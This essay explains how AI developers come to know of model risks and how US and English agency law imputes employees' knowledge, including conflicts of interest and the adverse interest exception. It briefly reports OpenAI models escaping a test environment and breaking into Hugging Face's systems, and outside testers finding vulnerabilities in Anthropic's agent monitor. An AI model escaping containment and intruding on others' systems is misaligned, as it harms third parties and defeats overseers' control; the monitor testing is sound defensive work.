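# When AI developers must disclose known model risks, and what happens when the people who know have a conflict of interest

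## What it means for an AI company to know of a model risk

AI developers test their models for dangerous abilities and monitor how people use them, so they often find a danger before anyone outside the company could. Several bodies of law determine whether they must disclose it and to whom, and under many of them the answer depends on what the developer knew. In the United States, the rules come from agency law, Delaware company law, securities law and a few state AI statutes. The European Union has its AI Act and a code of practice under it.

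A company learns of a risk through its people, such as the engineer who ran a test or the manager who read the result. A known model risk is a danger posed by a model, of which at least one person at the developer has evidence, whether or not the model has hurt anybody yet. Some people with that evidence own shares in the company or are responsible for a product that a bad result would delay. A conflicted person is someone who has a duty to report a risk and stands to lose money, position or reputation by reporting it.

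### How a developer finds out

Before a release, most findings come from evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do and how it behaves. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on risks that could kill thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars, describes two kinds. Scalable evaluations are automated, and each has an "indicative threshold", a score that OpenAI picks beforehand as a sign that the model may have reached a dangerous capability. Deep dives are slower and use human experts, laboratory studies or outside testers to check the automated results. Because OpenAI sets the threshold beforehand, anyone can later see whether a model reached it. The final decision leaves more room for judgment, because OpenAI also weighs other evidence, including how sound the test was.

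After releasing a model, a company has more ways to learn of its risks. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet California's and the EU's AI rules. It lists several ways a possible safety incident can come to light, including automated monitoring, an employee who escalates it, user complaints, or a call from a regulator or a journalist. Response teams then look for the root cause, which can reveal a weakness that no test had targeted.

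Outside testers can also give a developer evidence of risks that its own staff missed, even on a limited visit. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that third parties have typically tested a version of the model through an external interface, with no view of the developer's internal systems. In March 2026, however, a staff member from the evaluation group METR spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents, and found several vulnerabilities that Anthropic had not known about. That summer, METR and Redwood Research, another research group, spent six days at OpenAI after OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The two groups could not query the model involved, and they had to hand much of the analysis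 to AI agents that were often unreliable.

### From a test result to a release decision

At OpenAI, staff put the test results into a Capabilities Report and send it to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for a deep dive. If the model has crossed one, a Safeguards Report estimates the risk that remains once the protections are in place, and the group recommends for or against deployment. The chief executive or a designee then decides. That person also appoints the group's members and chair, and can act without waiting for the group. A committee of the board has "visibility into processes" and may review decisions and demand reports, and the board itself may reverse a decision, but these powers help only if the directors have some reason to use them.

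These arrangements are changing. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising the framework. In a later post, *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI requires a safety review before a model advances to each new stage and writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group. Who does the testing is also disputed. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) relied on a Financial Times report. OpenAI replied that it had not disbanded the team and that the research leaders for each risk area all report to its head of safety.

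Anthropic's process is similar. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Internal experts assess the risks and draft the report, and colleagues comment on it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve the report and decide what it means for development and release. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, receive the report and the internal comments after that decision. They must approve the report themselves only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rival models already pose much of the same danger.

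Other developers have written down less. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one company's framework a score of 10% for its incident escalation procedures. The framework mentions senior decision-makers at various stages but sets out no escalation procedure. If no document specifies who must receive a bad result and by when, a manager who withholds one may not be breaking any written rule. Even OpenAI's more detailed framework doesn't specify how many days a result may take to get from the test team to the advisory group.

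### Suspected risks, known risks and incidents

A suspected risk is one that nobody has evidence for yet. For example, an engineer thinks a new model might be good at writing malware, but no one has tested it. Once a test or a log supports the suspicion, the risk is known, even if its size remains uncertain. An incident is an event, such as a model breaking out of its test environment or a user getting real help with an attack.

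A company can know that a model poses a risk while only suspecting that it has the dangerous capability. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on August 7, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several days of internal tests on Astra, an upcoming model, together with expert assessments, had led it to conclude "last night" that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. One way for a model to meet that threshold is to find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI did not claim that Astra could do this, but it knew that the results were too strong to rule it out.

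For part of those few days, people at OpenAI had test results from which the company had not yet drawn a conclusion. The gap was short and ended in a public statement, but nothing about testing guarantees that such a gap will be short.

OpenAI says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out, even without direct evidence that they had. It also treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, since users may later find better ways to draw out an ability. A test that fails to find an ability therefore doesn't rule it out.

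OpenAI has a separate process for incidents. Its staff first decide whether a possible incident qualifies as a safety incident and how severe it is, and then whether any law requires a report. (California and New York each define the "critical safety incidents" that developers must report.) *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) likewise treats transparency about pre-release testing and reporting of harmful events after release as separate tools. A law about incidents may not cover a failed test, because the test has harmed nobody.

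### Actual knowledge, constructive knowledge and wilful blindness

Actual knowledge is a particular person's awareness of a fact. An engineer who reads a log in which the model wrote working malware has actual knowledge that the model did so.

Constructive knowledge is knowledge that the law attributes to someone who should have known a fact, given the information they had or could have found. Suppose a product lead receives three complaints in a week about the same dangerous answer and never connects them. She does not actually know that the model has a recurring fault, but a court may treat her as if she did. This distinction is common outside AI. Under the Maine Legislature's *MRS Title 31, §1002. Knowledge and Notice*, a person "knows" a fact only with actual knowledge of it, but "has notice" of it if other facts known to them at the time gave them reason to know it. Some rules also count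 what a reasonable inquiry would have uncovered.

Wilful blindness is the deliberate avoidance of a fact that someone strongly suspects to be true. For example, a research director who hears that a test went badly might tell the team not to send him the numbers. This differs from carelessness because he chooses not to find out. American courts often treat wilful blindness as equivalent to actual knowledge, since otherwise people could escape liability by refusing to look.

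The relevant state of mind depends on the claim. Most US securities fraud claims require scienter, meaning intent or recklessness, while a negligence claim usually depends on what a reasonable person would have known. These are primarily states of individual people, so attributing an engineer's knowledge to the company requires a further rule, imputation, which is the subject of DeMott's *When Is a Principal Charged with an Agent's Knowledge?* (2003).

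### Conflicts of interest

Someone has a conflict of interest when they have a duty to report a risk but a personal stake in keeping it quiet. At an AI developer, that stake is usually equity, career or reputation. Equity is the most obvious, since an employee's shares or options may lose value if a launch slips or a danger becomes public. An employee has a career stake when a bonus, a promotion or the job itself depends on the launch, or on a superior who wants it to go ahead. Someone who designed a safeguard, or vouched for it to colleagues, has a reputational stake even if no money is involved, because they will look wrong if it fails.

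Anthropic has a test for such conflicts, which it applies to external reviewers of its Risk Reports. The reviewing organisation, the individual reviewers and everyone above them in their reporting chain must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and these individuals must have no family, romantic or household ties to anyone at the company. Anthropic also wants reviewers whose revenue and reputation do not depend entirely on it and similar companies. Any Anthropic employee with shares in the company would fail this test. The people who build and test a model are best placed to discover its dangers, and developers commonly pay them partly in equity. A conflict is a reason to check what someone reported, but that person may still have reported promptly and in full.

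### Where a duty to disclose comes from

Duties to disclose a model risk come from four sources. First, employees owe their company a duty to pass on important facts. This duty grows out of agency, which the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) defines as a fiduciary relationship, one of loyalty and trust, in which the agent acts on the principal's behalf. Second, AI statutes and codes, such as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, require certain reports to public authorities. Third, anti-fraud law forbids a company to mislead investors or customers with false statements or half-truths. Fourth, tort law can require a warning to people whom a product may hurt.

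No single general duty covers every known model risk. A dangerous test result on an unreleased model may not count as an incident or contradict anything the company has told investors, and there may be no users to warn. The employee's duty to the company could still apply, but it doesn't require anyone to tell the public. The AI rules also have gaps. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that SB 53 requires quarterly summaries of the risks from models a developer uses internally, and that the EU code calls for information on how a model has been used, including in developing other models. They find that neither specifies what information about those internal uses a developer should disclose.

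### An invented case

In a hypothetical case, an evaluator at an AI developer runs an unreleased model through 100 trials, and the model gives dangerous help in 8 of them, above the company's limit of 5. Her manager holds shares in the company and has already approved the model's safety plan. Ten days before launch, he marks her result "under review", and nobody tells the chief executive or the board.

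The evaluator and the manager have actual knowledge of the result. The chief executive and the directors do not, and whether the law treats them as knowing depends on rules that cover more than what they personally know. The manager has a conflict of interest because he holds equity and because a failed test puts his approval of the safety plan in doubt, which threatens his reputation. The risk is known even though there has been no incident, because two people have evidence of it.

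The manager could be honest in labeling the result "under review." If the model's true rate of dangerous help were exactly at the 5% limit, and the trials were independent, 100 trials would still produce 8 or more such answers about 13% of the time. A standard 95% confidence interval around the observed 8% runs from roughly 4% to 15%, so the true rate could be just under the limit, and a careful manager might well want more data. If 1,000 trials gave the same 8%, the interval would shrink to about 6.5% to 10%, entirely above the limit. In the meantime, a developer that followed OpenAI's practice of treating a threshold as crossed until it could rule that out would act on the 8% result. The label alone doesn't show whether the manager is reviewing the result or delaying. Better evidence would be whether he orders the extra trials, and whether the people who decide on the launch hear about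 the result before they decide.

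## When an employee's knowledge counts as the company's

American lawyers usually cite § 5.03 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency for imputation, the rule that attributes an employee's knowledge to the company. The Restatement summarizes the common law and is not a statute, but courts rely on it. Under § 5.03, a principal, such as an employer, has notice of a fact that its agent "knows or has reason to know" when the fact is material to the agent's duties, even if the agent told no one.

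The American Law Institute gives an example in its note on *Dye v. Tamko*, a 2018 appeal. Homeowners had hired roofers, who opened packages of shingles with the manufacturer's terms, including an arbitration clause, printed on the wrapping. The Eleventh Circuit held that the terms bound the homeowners. The roofers had notice of the terms while doing the job they were hired for, so the court counted the roofers' notice as the homeowners' own.

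Nobody supposes that the homeowners had read the wrapping. DeMott, who was the Restatement's reporter (its lead drafter) when she wrote about the rule, accepts that imputation is a legal fiction but thinks it unlikely to fool anyone. Imputation serves only to settle the principal's legal position towards outsiders, so an agent cannot use it against his own principal. For example, a manager who hid a test result could not defend himself against his employer's lawsuit by arguing that the employer had known all along through him.

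### Who knew, what they knew and what their job was

The Restatement defines an employee as an agent whose principal controls, or has the right to control, how the work is done, so an evaluator and her manager are both agents of the developer. An organisation can also be an agent (Kleinberger 2011). An outside testing firm would be the developer's agent only if it had agreed to act on the developer's behalf and under the developer's control, and a firm that insists on its independence may not have agreed to this. Such a firm can still put the developer on notice. DeMott distinguishes an agent's knowledge from a notification, a message an outsider sends to affect the recipient's legal position. A notification generally takes effect once it reaches someone with authority to receive it, even if that person never reads it.

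The agent must know the fact or have reason to know it. DeMott's example is an estate agent who sees small piles of sawdust around a building, recognises them as a sign of termites and looks no further because she doesn't want to delay the sale. She has reason to know of the termites, and so does the seller who hired her. If imputation covered only actual knowledge, agents would have an incentive to stop looking at the first sign of trouble. An engineer who reads three transcripts in which a model writes working malware, and doesn't read the rest, is in much the same position.

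Now suppose the estate agent never visits the building. She has no reason to know of the termites, though she *should* know, because inspecting was her job. No knowledge passes to the seller, but he may still be liable for failing in his own duty if he owed the buyer an inspection and left it to an agent who didn't do it. Similarly, if a developer never runs a safety test, a court has no result to impute to it, so a claimant would have to show that the developer had a duty to run the test.

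According to DeMott, a principal does not have notice of a fact that its agent once knew but had forgotten by the time he acted for the principal. Courts disagree about who must prove whether the agent remembered. Some presume that an agent still remembers what he learned recently, while others require the outsider to show that he had the fact in mind. DeMott prefers the presumption, because agents may find it convenient to forget bad news. At a software company, access records may help settle the question by showing that an engineer recently opened a result.

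The last requirement is that the fact be material to the agent's duties, so a payroll clerk who overhears that a model failed a test does not give the company notice. A safety engineer who hears the same thing at a dinner party probably does, because most American courts ask whether a fact matters to the agent's work, not where the agent learned it. DeMott cites decisions from Alabama and Minnesota that go the other way. Knowledge that an agent must keep confidential is an exception. A lawyer's knowledge does not pass to one client if telling that client would betray another, and a North Carolina court refused to impute to an employer what its company doctor had learned from employees as patients. A researcher who joins a developer from a rival, still bound to keep the rival's test results secret, could fall under the same exception.

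An employee's knowledge can be imputed to the company, but the company's knowledge is not automatically imputed to each employee. A spokesperson who honestly repeats a false safety claim has therefore not committed fraud just because someone else at the company knew it was false. But the company cannot protect itself by keeping an agent ignorant. If it does so knowing that the agent will mislead a customer as a result, it is liable for using an innocent person to deceive.

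### Two reasons for the rule

The older explanation is that agents have a duty to pass on important facts, and the law presumes they have done so. The nineteenth-century judge Joseph Story defended this view, and many modern courts repeat it. The presumption also spares outsiders from having to prove what an employee told a boss in private.

The other explanation, based on risk, is that a company that chooses to act through other people should bear the consequences. Dalley, in *A Theory of Agency Law*, bases a general account of the subject on this idea, which she calls cost-benefit internalization. DeMott's version stresses the principal's control. The principal selects its agents, instructs them and decides what to pay them for, and it can signal without saying so that it would rather not hear bad news. Without imputation, it could profit from its agents' deals but disown their knowledge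 when a deal went badly.

In most cases the two explanations give the same answer, because most employees do report. The answers differ when a company can prove that an employee said nothing. If imputation were only a reasonable guess that the employee had reported, this proof should defeat it, but courts impute the knowledge anyway. A passage quoted in Chest of Books' *Liability Of Principal To Third Parties Part 3* reaches that result by treating the presumption as "conclusive", so that no evidence can rebut it, unless the agent had a private purpose that telling would endanger. A presumption that survives proof of the opposite is in effect a rule about who bears the risk. LexPlug's *Farr v. Newman*, a brief summary of a property case, similarly describes imputation as a substantive rule of law and not merely a presumption about evidence.

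The two explanations also diverge when the company has asked for silence, as when a research director tells the test team not to send him the numbers. An employee who obeys may have no duty to report them, and without that duty the law has no basis for presuming that the employee did. Courts would still impute the team's knowledge to the company, and only the risk explanation accounts for this.

When a company hires a researcher from a rival, the law doesn't treat it as knowing what she learned there in confidence, because she was never free to report it. A pure risk theory might well charge the company with that knowledge too, since it chose her and hopes to gain from her experience. The other important limit is the adverse interest exception. *Imputation, the Adverse Interest Exception, and the Curious Case of the Restatement* (Loewenstein, 2013) describes the exception as covering knowledge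 acquired in conduct entirely adverse to the principal.

Neither explanation fits every case, but the risk explanation fits more of them. It also suits a large developer better, because the company decides who receives test results and whether a late finding costs an employee a bonus. Imputation applies even to careful companies, and DeMott concedes that it can seem unfair to a principal that took every reasonable measure in choosing and monitoring its people. She answers that a rule based on fault would be harder to apply, and that a strict rule gives companies a strong reason to build reporting systems that work.

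### Facts divided among departments

Section 5.03 is easiest to apply when one person knows all the relevant facts, but in a large company there may be no such person. Suppose a developer's red team, which attacks models to find their weaknesses, knows that a certain prompt gets a model to give dangerous medical advice. The deployment team knows that it has switched off one customer's filter for that prompt. The sales team knows that the customer runs a service for teenagers. Each fact seems fairly harmless on its own, and the danger could last for years without anyone knowing all three.

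American courts can sometimes add such facts together under a doctrine called collective knowledge. The best-known case involved the Bank of New England. On 31 occasions between May 1983 and July 1984, James McDonough handed a single teller at a branch of the bank between two and four cheques, each for less than $10,000, and left with more than $10,000 in cash. Federal rules required the bank to report any cash transaction above $10,000 within 15 days, but it reported none of these until May 1985, shortly after a grand jury subpoena arrived. The jury convicted the bank on all 31 counts. McDonough and two head tellers also stood trial but were not convicted.

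In *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.*, the trial judge told the jury that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what its employees knew within the scope of their employment. If employee A knew one part of the reporting requirement, B another and C a third, the bank knew all of it. On appeal, the bank argued that this allowed a jury to convict it merely for negligently running a poor communications network. Judge Bownes (1987) upheld the instruction for the appeals court. He reasoned that corporations divide duties and operations into small components, and that the sum of those components is what the corporation knows. A company cannot plead innocence by arguing that no single employee held enough of the information to understand what it meant.

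Knowledge was less scattered among the bank's employees than the jury instruction suggests. Both head tellers knew how McDonough made his withdrawals and knew about the bank's filing obligations. A former teller testified that one of them had once deliberately not filed a report because McDonough was "a good customer". A jury that believed this did not need to combine what different employees knew. The decision clearly approves of collective knowledge, but the court did not have to apply the doctrine to a company whose employees each knew only one fact that was innocent by itself.

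The bank's objection is strongest on intent. If an evaluator knows that a model failed a safety test, and a salesman in another city honestly tells a customer that it passed them all, combining their knowledge shows that the company made a false statement and had the facts to know better. It doesn't show that anyone meant to deceive. Facts can be pooled because they are about the world, and it makes sense to ask what a company could have seen if it had put its records together. But an intention has to belong to someone, so combining what two honest employees know can't create an intent to deceive.

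Bownes's opinion leaves room for this. The crime required willfulness as well as knowledge, and the trial judge dealt with willfulness separately. To find it, the jury had to conclude either that one employee had willfully failed to file a report, or that the bank as an institution had shown "flagrant organizational indifference" to its obligations. The jury could judge indifference by how the bank taught its staff the rules, whether it checked that they complied, and how it responded to warnings. On August 7, 1984, law enforcement warned the branch that McDonough's transactions were reportable. The bank still had time to report his July 31 withdrawal, but it didn't. The court allowed the jury to treat this inaction as evidence of the bank's earlier state of mind.

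A developer facing a similar claim would therefore have to account for both what its staff knew and what it did after a warning. If it left a finding "under review" for months without running new tests, it would look indifferent.

How far courts will go beyond this is disputed. In *AI Accountability from the Outside In*, Petrin (2026) cites *Gutter v. E.I. DuPont* (2000) and *Romo v. Ford* (2002) as cases in which American courts recognised "collective scienter" or something like it, combining several employees' states of mind into the company's own. Securities fraud has its own body of law on a company's scienter. *When AI Models Access Nonpublic Information*, a law-firm memo for financial firms by Michael, Griswold and colleagues, is more cautious. It says that a firm is not automatically treated as knowing everything its employees know, although courts may attribute to it the knowledge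 of staff acting within their responsibilities. The safer reading for a developer is that courts can combine what different employees know, but that a claim requiring intent still needs either a culpable person or an organisation that plainly didn't care.

### The English approach

English law distinguishes more sharply between senior people and everyone else. Petrin traces this distinction to *Lennard's Carrying Co v. Asiatic Petroleum*, a 1915 House of Lords decision. A wrong by someone who counts as the company's "directing mind" can be the company's own wrong. A wrong by someone lower down can make the company vicariously liable, meaning that it is liable for an employee's wrong without having committed one itself. Petrin writes that, apart from strict liability, these are the only ways to hold a company liable for harm outside contract in Britain and Canada.

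On this view a claimant always has to find a human being who did something wrong, which is a problem when knowledge is scattered. In the example of the teenagers' service, no employee of the developer knew enough to be at fault for deceiving anyone. An American claimant could try to treat what three teams knew, taken together, as the company's knowledge. In England the claimant would do better to look for carelessness, for instance by whoever switched off the filter without asking why it was there.

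English courts have also been stricter about which of an agent's knowledge they treat as the company's. In *Société Générale v. Tramways Union* (1884), a company secretary learned of a claim over some of the company's shares at a will reading on the day of a relative's funeral. The court refused to treat his knowledge as the company's because he had not been there on company business. DeMott contrasts this with the usual American approach, under which his knowledge would have counted if it mattered to his job.

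In *Blackburn v. Vigors*, a marine insurance case, the buyers of a policy had used one set of brokers and later, in good faith, took out further insurance through others after the ship had already been lost. According to Chest of Books' *Of Notice To An Agent Part 2*, the Court of Appeal refused them payment because of what their first brokers knew. The House of Lords reversed that decision because an agent's knowledge counts only in the matter on which he is acting. A developer might similarly argue that its test team's knowledge doesn't count because the team had no part in negotiating a particular customer's contract.

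That argument has limits. DeMott doubts that a modern English court would follow the funeral case if the company had gone on to tell a lender that it knew of no claims on its shares. And in *Lloyd v. Grace, Smith & Co.* (1912), the House of Lords held a firm liable when an employee defrauded a client for his own gain, although the firm neither knew nor profited. So if an English developer's employee knowingly deceived a customer, the customer might win without proving that any director knew.

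### What only a log or an AI agent has recorded

All of these rules depend on a person knowing something, but developers increasingly use software to monitor their models. A monitoring system might scan a day's conversations, flag 40 in which a model helped someone write malware, and post a summary to a dashboard that nobody opens. The evidence would then be on the company's servers without anyone having seen it.

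Under current agency law, the monitoring system is not an agent whose knowledge counts as the company's. Kleinberger's 2011 textbook states that a machine or computer program cannot be an agent, even when it acts as an intermediary. The Restatement's definition supports this, since it requires a person who agrees to act for another. Petrin, writing in May 2026, finds that the law still reserves this role for humans and legal entities, and sees no sign of courts or legislatures moving to change it. A program can be an instrument through which a company acts, and by that logic an unread log resembles files in an unopened cabinet, which the company holds but no agent has read.

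The people around the system may still know enough. If an on-call engineer sees an alert reading "40 severe flags" and ignores it, she has reason to know something is wrong, as the estate agent did when she saw the sawdust. If a manager turns the alerts off to avoid seeing them, a court could find wilful blindness. Even if nobody saw anything, the company could be liable for failing to check the dashboard if it owed its customers a duty to check it every day.

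Michael and colleagues expect a regulator to take this approach to insider trading, though no reported case has yet involved a trade by or through an AI model. They think the Securities and Exchange Commission would not need to prove that a model "knew" its information was confidential. It could ask who approved the data, whether anyone knew what the data contained, and whether a person reviewed the output. Similar questions would suit a safety log, directed at whoever set up the monitoring and decided where its alerts would go.

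There is a case for also treating the log as the company's knowledge. The developer built the monitor to find this kind of fact and controls who sees the output. As software takes over more of the reading, employees will see a smaller share of what a company records, so a developer could know less in law even as its records grow. DeMott worried about companies that leave bad facts with employees who take no part in the company's dealings with outsiders, and leaving those facts with software could have the same effect.

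However, a large developer stores more text than its staff could ever read. If every line counted as known, the company would know of a flaw as soon as a user typed a complaint about it, and there would be no distinction between knowing something and being able to find it out. A narrower rule could cover only what a system flagged as serious and was supposed to bring to a person's attention, but § 5.03 does not currently contain such a rule.

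Petrin considers true gaps in accountability rare, because courts can usually trace harm from an AI system to some failure in how a company designed, tested or supervised it. A tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada responsible for wrong information that its website's chatbot had given a customer, without asking whether the chatbot itself had done wrong. Petrin does acknowledge a gap when an offence requires knowledge or specific intent that no human or company had. The unread dashboard is an example of this gap whenever a law punishes only a company that *knew*.

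### The invented case, day by day

To find the day the developer in the invented case knew of the failed test, suppose the events took place over a single week.

| Day | What happens | What the company probably knows under § 5.03 |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | The trials finish overnight and software records the 8 dangerous answers | Nothing yet, because nobody has read the log |
| Wednesday | The evaluator reads the result | That the model gave dangerous help in 8 of 100 trials |
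| Thursday | She tells her manager | The same fact, now through two employees |
| Friday | He marks the result "under review" | The same fact, with a record of how he handled it |

The best answer is Wednesday, because the evaluator is an agent, she actually knows the result, and testing the model is her job. Section 5.03 gives her no grace period to report it. The closest thing to an express timing rule is in partnership law, where, as DeMott notes, a partner's knowledge immediately counts as the partnership's. A developer could reply that if imputation rests on a presumption that employees report what they know, the law should allow a reasonable time for the report to arrive. The risk explanation doesn't allow for that delay, and a day or two would rarely matter with the launch still more than a week away. A reporting statute can also set its own starting point.

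On Wednesday, the company knows the test result. It does not know that the model's true rate of dangerous help is above the 5% limit, but the 8 dangerous answers give the evaluator good reason to suspect it. A court could find that the company had enough information to be required to inquire further.

Under imputation, the evaluator's knowledge counts as the company's, but not as the chief executive's or the directors'. A claim against the company could therefore succeed on facts that would not support a claim of knowing wrongdoing against its chief executive.

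If the evaluator had known only the score and a colleague on the policy team had known only the limit, neither would have known that the model had failed. Under the collective knowledge doctrine, a court could still treat the company as having known of the failure from Wednesday, provided the colleague knew the limit by then.

Now suppose on the following Monday a salesman tells a hospital that the model passed all its safety tests. He believes it. If the manager knew the salesman was going to say this and let him, the company has misled the hospital through an innocent employee. If the manager didn't know about the meeting, the hospital can show that the statement was false and that the company had notice of the result, but it will struggle to show that anyone intended to deceive it. It would probably do better with a claim that doesn't require intent, such as negligence or breach of warranty.

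## What changes when the person who knows gains from silence

The manager in the invented case stands to gain by keeping quiet, which raises the question of whether it is fair to treat his employer as knowing what he had a reason to hide from it. Under § 5.04 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, the adverse interest exception applies to agents who turn against their principals. It would not cover most people with a conflict of interest at an AI developer, because their silence usually helps the company as well as themselves.

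Under § 5.04, a principal does not have notice of what an agent knows if the agent acts against the principal in a matter, "intending to act solely for the agent's own purposes" or for those of another person. This exception does not cover an engineer whose honest mistake costs the company millions, because the engineer did not mean to harm it. Nor does it cover a manager who hides a bad result partly so that the company can launch on time, because he is not acting solely for himself.

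DeMott explains the rule with the example of an art collector who hires an agent to buy land for a museum. The agent discovers that a third person has an unrecorded claim on the land and doesn't mention it. If he keeps quiet to protect his commission, the law treats the collector as knowing of the claim. If he keeps quiet because the seller bribed him, it generally does not. He puts money ahead of his duty in both cases, but the collector created the first incentive by making his pay depend on a completed purchase, whereas she had no control over the bribe.

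A developer that pays its staff in shares is much like the collector who offers a commission. It gave the manager a stake in the launch, and it bears the risk that he will keep quiet to protect that stake. A secret payment from a rival that wanted the developer to release a dangerous model would be closer to the bribe.

### Limits on the exception

Even when an agent has turned completely against the company, Section 5.04 still imputes his knowledge to it if this is needed to protect an outsider who dealt with the company in good faith. The Ninth Circuit's *Adverse Interest Exception*, a model jury instruction updated in August 2026, covers this limit on the exception and several others. All of them also require that the agent acted within his authority.

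A plaintiff can rely on the good-faith limit only if it did not know, and had no reason to know, that the agent was working against the company. A hospital that believed a developer's salesman would normally qualify, but not if its own purchasing officer helped the salesman hide the test result.

A company also loses the exception if it ratifies what the agent did, by approving it afterwards, or knowingly benefits from it. Suppose a rival bribed the manager to bury the failed test, and the board finds out two months after the launch. If the board keeps selling the model unchanged, the company knowingly benefits from his silence. Money the company earned before the board found out is different. In DeMott's example, the collector whose agent took a bribe can answer that she paid for the land in good faith before she knew about the claim.

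Under the sole actor rule, the adverse interest exception may not help a company if the disloyal agent was its only representative or only officer in charge. The usual reason for the exception is that a disloyal agent hides things from his principal, but a founder who runs a company alone has nobody to hide them from. The rule could matter at a start-up whose founder approves every release, but it would rarely matter at a developer with a working board and several layers of management.

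English courts apply the exception more generously, according to DeMott. They define adverse interest more broadly, and a principal can keep a benefit without losing the exception.

### New York's "total abandonment" test

New York has one of the strictest versions of the exception, which comes from the New York Court of Appeals' *Center v. Hampton Affiliates, Inc* (1985). Frank Silverman had agreed to transfer 10 of his 100 shares in a company to the plaintiff, but he and his estate instead transferred all the shares to other buyers, including the successor company. Someone who buys shares in good faith, without notice of another person's claim, can normally keep them, and the successor company argued that it was such a buyer. But Gross, its lawyer and one of its directors, had known about Silverman's promise.

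The company replied that Gross had a serious conflict of interest and had tried, with Silverman, to defraud it. The court found these allegations insufficient to prevent imputation. It held that imputation fails only if the agent has "totally abandoned" the principal's interests and is acting entirely for his own or another's purposes. A conflict of interest is not enough, nor is proof that the agent was acting mainly for someone else.

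According to the board minutes, Gross told the other two directors about the claim only after the transfer was complete. The court therefore found no evidence that the company had actual knowledge in time. The plaintiff's only remaining argument against the company was imputation, which would treat Gross's knowledge as the company's, and the court sent the case back for a trial on that question.

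The same court considered the test again in 2010, in *Kirschner v. KPMG LLP*, which involved much more money. Refco was a large broker whose chief executive had used a series of loans, apparently from 1998 onwards, to hide hundreds of millions of dollars in bad debts. Refco sold shares to the public in August 2005, disclosed the scheme in October and went bankrupt. A trustee for unpaid creditors then brought Refco's own legal claims against its banks, law firm and accountants, arguing that they had helped with the fraud or carelessly missed it.

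In this case the outsiders wanted the executives' fraud imputed to Refco. Under a doctrine called *in pari delicto*, courts refuse to settle disputes between two wrongdoers. If the fraud counted as Refco's own, Refco was a wrongdoer and the trustee could not recover. The trustee therefore needed the adverse interest exception and argued that it should apply whenever insiders meant to benefit themselves.

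The court refused because insiders who commit fraud nearly always hope to gain something, so the trustee's version would have covered almost every corporate fraud that led to a lawsuit. The judges limited the exception to cases such as "outright theft or looting or embezzlement", in which the company is the victim. Refco's insiders had made the company look healthy and then sold their own shares at inflated prices. That was not theft from Refco, and the people who lost money were the buyers and others outside the company. An agent has not totally abandoned the company's interests as long as the fraud helps the company survive, attract customers and raise money.

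Two further points in the opinion matter for AI developers. First, the court observed that companies often use stock options and bonuses to align an insider's interests with their own, so profiting through them does not in itself mean that an insider has acted against the company. Second, the exception requires some harm to the company, but the damage caused by a fraud's exposure does not count. Exposure nearly always hurts the company, and if that were enough, a company could disclaim responsibility for a fraud as soon as it stopped being useful.

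The dissenting judge accepted the general principles of agency law but objected to applying them so rigidly in favour of professionals whose job was to catch the fraud. The judge argued that a fraud that only keeps an insolvent company operating does not truly benefit it and may increase its losses. The judge also argued that auditors have less reason to look for fraud if they face no damages for missing it.

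### The dispute over the Restatement

Outside professionals have usually won cases like Refco's. In the typical dispute Loewenstein describes, new management sues the auditors, lawyers or bankers who failed to stop its predecessors' fraud, the professionals reply that the company itself knew, and the company invokes the adverse interest exception. He writes that the Third Restatement may have changed settled law. If so, lawyers should be careful about citing § 5.04 as a neutral summary of the cases, at least when a company is suing its own advisers.

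The good-faith limit could make a difference. A rule that protects only outsiders who deal with the company in good faith gives no defence to an auditor who helped executives hide a fraud. DeMott wrote in 2003 that imputation does not protect a professional who is "in cahoots with the officer". Pennsylvania's highest court reached the same result in 2010, allowing a merely careless auditor to rely on imputation but not one who had colluded. New Jersey had gone further in 2006 and stopped careless auditors from using the defence against innocent shareholders. New York considered both approaches in *Kirschner v. KPMG LLP* and adopted neither.

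A developer could have a similar dispute with an outside testing firm. Suppose the firm agreed with the manager to leave the 8 dangerous answers out of its report, and the developer later sued the firm. In Pennsylvania the firm could not defend itself by arguing that the developer had known about the answers through the manager. In New York it probably could, unless the manager had totally abandoned the developer's interests.

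### A case where the exception applied

In 1988, Gould sold its Ocean Systems division to Martin Marietta as part of a $117.5 million deal. The division designed towed sonar arrays, listening devices that ships and submarines pull behind them, and was offering a new one to the US Navy. When the sale closed on September 30, the division's staff became Martin Marietta's employees. The Navy accepted the proposal the following January, but the array was too noisy. The Navy ended the contract after three years of attempts to fix the array. Martin Marietta sued Gould for $30 million, partly for misrepresenting the product.

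Gould argued that the lawsuit came too late. Maryland gave plaintiffs three years to sue from the day they knew, or should have known, of the wrong. Gould's former staff supposedly knew about the misstatements when they joined Martin Marietta. Gould argued that Martin Marietta had therefore known from that day, and that the time limit had run out.

Judge Michael (1995) rejected this argument for the Fourth Circuit in *Martin Marietta Corporation v. Gould, Inc*. The staff had learned the facts while working for Gould, and had represented Gould in sale negotiations against Martin Marietta, their future employer. Their interests in that sale were completely opposed to Martin Marietta's. They could be expected to conceal what they knew, so the court would not presume that they had passed it on. The court read the facts in Martin Marietta's favour because Gould was trying to win without a trial.

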